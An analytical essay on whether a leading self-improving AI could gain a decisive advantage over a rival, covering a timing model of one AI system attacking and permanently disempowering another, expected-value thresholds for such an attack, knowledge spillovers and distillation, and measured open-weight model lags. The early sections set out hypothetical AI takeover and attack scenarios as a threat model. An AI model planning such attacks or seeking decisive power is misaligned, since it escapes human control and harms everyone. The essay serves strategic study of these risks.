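The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper, reduce this question to four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from when a system first exists to when it begins pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Lag time is how much later the second system begins its takeoff. Attack time and defence time are how long a system then needs to prepare and carry out each action. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.

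The leader can attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower's defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. If T is takeoff time, the leader therefore prevails when

$$T + \text{attack time} < \text{lag} + T + \text{defence time}$$

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

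In this model, a slow takeoff does not protect the follower. Both systems take longer to become dangerous, but the slower pace delays the follower's defence at least as much as it delays the attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the lengths of time as uncertain. In one of their cases, the lag averages 15 units of time (days, for example), the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the follower's defence is ready at 18 and the attack at 30, a margin of 12 with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin falls below zero, more than about 2.75 standard deviations under its average, which has a probability of about 0.3%. In another case, the lag is 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, and the leader is almost certain to win.

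The lag of 60 days is far longer than the lag between two nearly identical systems. For the pair that doubles in capability every year with a 1% lead, the lag is 5.2 days. If an attack still takes six days to prepare and a defence three, the leader prevails, because its rival's defence isn't ready until 8.2 days (the 5.2-day lag plus three days), even though the leader is never more than 1% more capable. With a lead of 0.1%, the lag is about half a day and the defence is ready in time.

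As the lag shrinks towards zero, the condition becomes that attack is faster than defence. If attack is faster, the follower isn't protected however small the lag is. The leader can't win in this model if defence is faster by more than the lag, no matter how capable the leader has become in the meantime.

Whether attack or defence is faster is an open question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on computer security research to argue that it depends on how much effort both sides invest. Suppose a defender's system has ten equally obscure flaws and each side has time to find only one. They have a one in ten chance of finding the same flaw, so the attacker usually has an opening. If both sides can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can fix them and the attacker loses this advantage. More capable systems might therefore favour defence, at least where defenders can repair what they find.

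### When capability affects the timing

The model's main result depends on the simplifying assumptions that both systems have the same takeoff time, that the first always attacks and the second always defends, that each knows its position, and that the times fully determine the outcome.

The first assumption matters more than it may seem. If the leader's takeoff lasts a year and the follower's is 5% slower, the follower falls another 18 days behind, more than three times the lag from a 1% head start. This extra lag grows with the length of the takeoff, so a longer takeoff favours the leader in this case.

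The model also doesn't directly include the capability ratio. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let computing power, resources and intelligence influence the attack and defence times, but they don't work out how. In the isolated r = 2 example, the leader is briefly 10,000 times as capable as a follower only 3.6 days behind. With an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of three days, the follower survives. But a system so far ahead seems unlikely to still need 30 days. If attack time falls as the ratio rises, the growth law does affect the outcome, and a bounded ratio is useful because it limits how much faster the leader can act.

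Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to let the systems decide whether to attack. A leader that maximises expected value attacks if its chance of winning exceeds

$$\frac{U_{\text{refrain}} - U_{\text{fail}}}{U_{\text{win}} - U_{\text{fail}}}$$

where each U is the value it places on refraining, on attacking and failing, or on attacking and winning. If winning is worth 100, refraining 50 and failure 0, it needs a chance above 50%. If failure is worth 45, because the rival wouldn't retaliate or stop trading, a chance of just over 9% is enough. Heavy penalties for failure therefore protect a follower even where attack has the advantage.

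If either system can attack, two nearly identical systems may each be in danger from the other, whereas with a larger gap only the follower would be. The follower can win if its lag plus its attack time is less than the leader's defence time, provided the leader hasn't attacked first. Suppose an attack takes six days and a defence takes ten. If the lag is five days, only the leader can beat an opponent that just defends. If the lag is two days, the follower can do so too.

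But systems that are almost equally capable may not know which of them is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty makes attack less attractive, since a system that turns out to be behind is less likely to succeed and may lose everything if it neglected its defence. Having more rivals also makes attack less attractive. A leader with an 80% chance of beating each of four independent opponents has only a 41% chance of beating all four.

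A close race also rules out slow ways of turning a lead into lasting control. Earning enough to outbid a rival for chips and staff, or gaining enough political influence to hold it back, would probably take longer than the few months that separate close competitors. By then, the follower might have reached or passed the level at which the leader started. With a lag of five days, the leader would have to finish within days or keep its rival from catching up in the meantime.

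## Catching up by imitation, and the gaps measured so far

A leader has difficulty staying ahead of a rival that can copy it. A follower that reads the leader's papers, hires its staff or trains on its models' outputs improves faster than its own research would allow, and the further behind it is, the more there is for it to copy. Economists call these flows of knowledge spillovers, and they can keep two systems close in capability even if the growth law or unequal hardware would otherwise drive them apart.

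### How copying limits a lead

Let x be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio. Suppose that without copying the leader's growth rate would be higher by a constant d, so x would rise by d every year, and that copying closes a fraction φ of x per year. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = d - \varphi x$$

The two effects balance when x = d/φ, so wherever the systems start, the ratio settles at

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} \to e^{d/\varphi}$$

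It stays within ten if the systems start within a factor of ten and d/φ is at most ln 10, or about 2.3.

For example, suppose the leader improves tenfold a year and the follower would improve fivefold on its own, so d is ln 2, or about 0.69. Without copying, the ratio doubles every year and passes ten after a little over three years. With φ = 1 and a 1% initial lead, the ratio is 1.56 after one year and 1.82 after two, and it settles at 2. From then on, the follower also improves tenfold a year and stays 3.6 months behind the leader.

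| φ per year | Time for copying alone to halve x | Ratio settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 1.4 |
| 1 | 8 months | 2 |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 32 |

Even slow copying is enough to bound the gap here, but only because d is constant. If d starts at 0.69 and rises by 0.69 every year, the ratio doubles every year even with φ = 1, just as it would with d constant at 0.69 and no copying.

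Accelerating self-improvement makes d rise in this way. If both systems follow the same power law, a small lead shrinks only while φ is larger than r − 1 times the current growth rate. At tenfold growth a year and Forethought's median exponent of 1.05, a φ of 0.12 is enough. At its most explosive exponent, 1.43, φ has to be about 1. The required φ rises as growth speeds up, so copying at a constant φ eventually loses unless growth levels off first. "Eventually" can be a long way off, though. With φ = 1 and r = 1.05, the lead starts to widen only once capability doubles about every 13 days. (Sytsma's RAND model combines the leader's feedback and the follower's copying in the single number p.)

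The bound also fails if the leader becomes secretive enough. If the ratio has settled at 2 and the leader then cuts φ from 1 to 0.2, the ratio rises toward 32 and passes 10 after a little over four years. If copying stops altogether, the ratio reaches 10 in 2.3 years.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower that instantly understood a new model would still need a training run of perhaps three months to use what it had learned. The leader's gain over those three months therefore sets a minimum for the gap. That minimum is a factor of 1.8 if the leader improves tenfold a year, and a factor of ten if it improves 10,000-fold a year.

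### How knowledge reaches the follower

Rivals can learn from a breakthrough even if its inventors publish few details, because they now know that it is possible. In November 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several developers had their own within months. One was DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model before many American companies did.

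Knowledge also flows to the leader, which makes φ smaller than a list of successful imitations would suggest. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Staff also move in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The net flow of talent may well favour the developers already ahead.

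Theft is harder to document because a successful thief has no reason to disclose it. Unlike the other channels, it would close much of the software gap at once. Suppose the gap is entirely in software and doubles every year. A follower that stole the leader's latest model every three years would never be more than eight times behind, even if it learned nothing in between.

The best-documented recent dispute is over distillation, which usually means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). It also reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

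It is uncertain how much imitation helps. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model that uses nearly as many parameters per token, the copy scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. The smallest copy scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a developer's computing power several times more effective, but not ten times. It adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would be strange if copying could replace research.

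Moonshot probably did most of the work on Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on its own. Interconnects argues that distillation from American models contributed little, and credits Moonshot's execution on data, algorithms and scale. If that is right, blocking distillation would slow followers down less than critics of distillation hope.

Developers and governments are now trying to block it anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that developers increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that rivals want to train on. It estimates that the Chinese lag, then between three and six months, could grow to nine. In the formula, if d is unchanged, a lag that doubles from 4.5 months to nine means φ has halved. But the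 United States was also making it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips in other Asian countries, which raises d, so a longer lag wouldn't show how much of the change came from secrecy.

### Whether a leader can afford to hoard

In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman asks whether AI projects will sell their advances or keep them to themselves. Selling them would let anyone with enough money build a leading system. But if projects keep their advances, the leading project could at some point put all its effort into improving itself and leave its rivals behind.

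Hoffman gives three reasons why the top projects might stay level even if they keep their algorithms secret:

- The most profitable use of an AI system may be to rent it out, and rivals can then use it to build their own.
- Ideas leak, and repeating something known to work can be faster than exploring the unknown.
- Returns may diminish, so that laggards profit from catching up while the leader gains little by going further.

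In his framework, each project divides its effort between its own intelligence and the other inputs it needs, in whatever proportion makes it grow fastest. A small example shows why total secrecy is expensive. Suppose capability is √(HS), where H is hardware and S is software. The system spends a share q of its effort on improving its software and sells its services with the rest to pay for hardware. Its long-run growth rate is then proportional to

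$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

which is largest when q is one half, whatever hardware costs. If the system spends only a tenth of its effort on trade, it grows at 60% of the best rate. If it stops trading altogether, its hardware stays fixed and its growth becomes linear. Take two systems that both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them in a year. After 5.6 years, the one that trades is at 49 and the one that hides is at 4.9.

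A leader that depends on customers can't withdraw from the market to protect its secrets. This gives followers some protection against being left behind, but less if the leader has another source of money. A government can pay for the hardware, and a system could earn money in ways that don't expose its outputs to rivals, such as the financial speculation Hoffman mentions.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers the same tension in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. By a soft takeoff he means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He lists factors that could change the length of a lead during it:

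| Shortens the lead | Lengthens the lead |
|---|---|
| A project that doesn't sell its innovations earns less and may lose to projects that do | Only the project that hoards an innovation can use it |
| Spies, hacking, leaks and defections | Large companies lobby for rules that keep competitors out |
| | The known leader attracts talent and investment more easily |
| | More users bring more data, which improves the product |

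Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that hoarding ideas gets easier when progress is fast. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. In a soft takeoff, a single company could hold the important ideas, and rivals would have only a few years or months to obtain them.

He later found that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower learns 50 new ideas a year. The follower is then two years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower learns 500 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only 2.4 months. To stay two years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 1,000 ideas.

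If every project shares nothing, the lag stays constant, as in the isolated systems considered earlier. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the lag shrinks dramatically as they accelerate. He concludes that a widely shared takeoff works against a decisive advantage, nearly the opposite of his original argument.

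His correction is right about the lag, but a shorter lag doesn't mean a smaller capability ratio. If research becomes ten times as fast and the lag falls to a tenth, the leader improves as much during the new lag as it did during the old one, so the ratio stays the same.

The ratio depends on whether copying speeds up as much as research does. A reader of the review suggested that leaks and spying are largely social processes that may not keep pace, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would be enough. In the earlier example, where the ratio settles at 2, making research ten times as fast raises d tenfold. If φ stays at 1, the ratio settles at 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, instead. If φ also rises tenfold, because AI systems speed up the copying too, the ratio stays at 2 and the lag falls from 3.6 months to 11 days. A lag that short would also require training runs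 far shorter than three months.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this comparison overlaps heavily with a comparison of the two countries.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast. The lag τ in the earlier sections is forward-looking, while published figures are nearly always backward-looking. The two are equal if the follower repeats the leader's path.

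Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the best available model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it looked for the last date on which the best available model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It had earlier found a lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month estimate uses a lenient test, which counts a model as having caught up if it has at least a 5% chance of being the better one. If Epoch AI instead requires a higher score, the average lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion in which a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to about a 3.4-fold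 difference in efficiency.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model that was almost seven months old.

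AISI cautions that this finding can't be extended to other capabilities or used to predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. In April, two closed models had shown some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had observed. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those gains, so it was probably further behind the leading models of June than the lag suggests.

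Later measurements are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months on cyber tasks (October 2026) and about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). Since the tests differ, these figures don't show that the lag has grown.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in May 2026. It used nine benchmarks, including two that it described as held out and uncontaminated, meaning that developers couldn't have trained on the questions. Using these two may explain part of why its estimate is larger than Epoch AI's four months. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private benchmarks, finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests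 may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and those companies may run the models badly.

The sources also disagree about the trend. The Decoder points out that CAISI's data show the gap between the United States and China widening, while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. It adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Bloomberg Intelligence finds that the gap is narrowing. Its October 2026 comparison, reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, used scores on the benchmark LiveBench. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, a gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

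A 3% difference in scores isn't a 3% difference in capability, because both models are approaching the scale's maximum. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one scored 47, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of that gap also comes from how it was measured.

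A single model can be ahead on one task and far behind on another. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had nearly erased the American lead. But when AISI and CAISI tested it on exploiting software flaws, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI notes that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it used only one benchmark, with 41 tasks.

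Lags also move in cycles, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. At the start of each era, such as that of reasoning models, one developer jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. In the formula, d rises suddenly with each new idea and falls again as the idea spreads. An average over several months can hide a much higher peak.

The gap at the very top of the field is smaller still. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. If two isolated systems followed the same law with no luck involved, the lead would never change. But part of the count reflects release schedules. Two equally good developers that took turns releasing models, each once every 14 weeks, would swap the lead every seven weeks.

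### From a lag to a capability ratio

As before, the capability ratio equals the growth over the lag. For a backward-looking lag, this is the leader's own past growth:

$$\text{gap in orders of magnitude} = \text{lag in years} \times \text{growth in orders of magnitude a year}$$

At tenfold growth a year, a four-month lag is a gap of a factor of about 2.2. The same lag becomes a factor of ten only if growth reaches a thousandfold a year.

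| Measurement | Lag | Ratio at tenfold growth a year | Yearly growth that would make it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months | 2.2 | 1,000-fold |
| Same index, stricter test | 6 months | 3.2 | 100-fold |
| AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 months | 2.2 to 3.8 | 52-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 | 52-fold to 100-fold |
| CAISI, five fields | 8 months | 4.6 | 32-fold |
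| Tom's Hardware, possible future lag | 9 months | 5.6 | 22-fold |

All the ratios are below ten, but how far below depends heavily on which lag is right. With CAISI's lag of eight months, a tenfold gap would require growth of only 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, instead of 3. The conversion also assumes that each skill improves at the general pace, which is doubtful for cyber capabilities after the jumps of April 2026.

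Developers may also leave their best models unreleased, which would make the true gap larger. If the leader's best unreleased model is three months ahead of its best public one, a six-month public lag is really nine months, and the ratio is 5.6 instead of 3.2. Epoch AI can't include unreleased models in its index because they have no public scores.

The benchmarks also compare single models, not how much work a developer can do with them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so it could run far more copies of a model that is only a few times better. The total useful work these companies can do may already differ by more than a factor of ten. But the companies are far less alike than two nearly identical systems would be, and MiniMax's and Zhipu's models are still only months behind, which suggests that copying does a lot to narrow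 the gap.

These lags don't show how far apart two isolated self-improving systems would drift. People still direct most AI research, so the data come from a period when AI's contribution to its own improvement was at most a modest part of progress. Epoch AI expects this to change within a few years, and notes that the developers with the most computing power could then pull ahead even if the ratio of their hardware to their rivals' stayed fixed.

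The developers also learned from each other the whole time, so a steady lag determines only the ratio d/φ, not d or φ separately. A six-month lag at tenfold growth a year fits d = 0.69 and φ = 0.6, but it fits values three times as large equally well. The two cases could be told apart only if copying stopped. The leader would then take about 20 months to get ten times ahead in the first case and less than seven months in the second.
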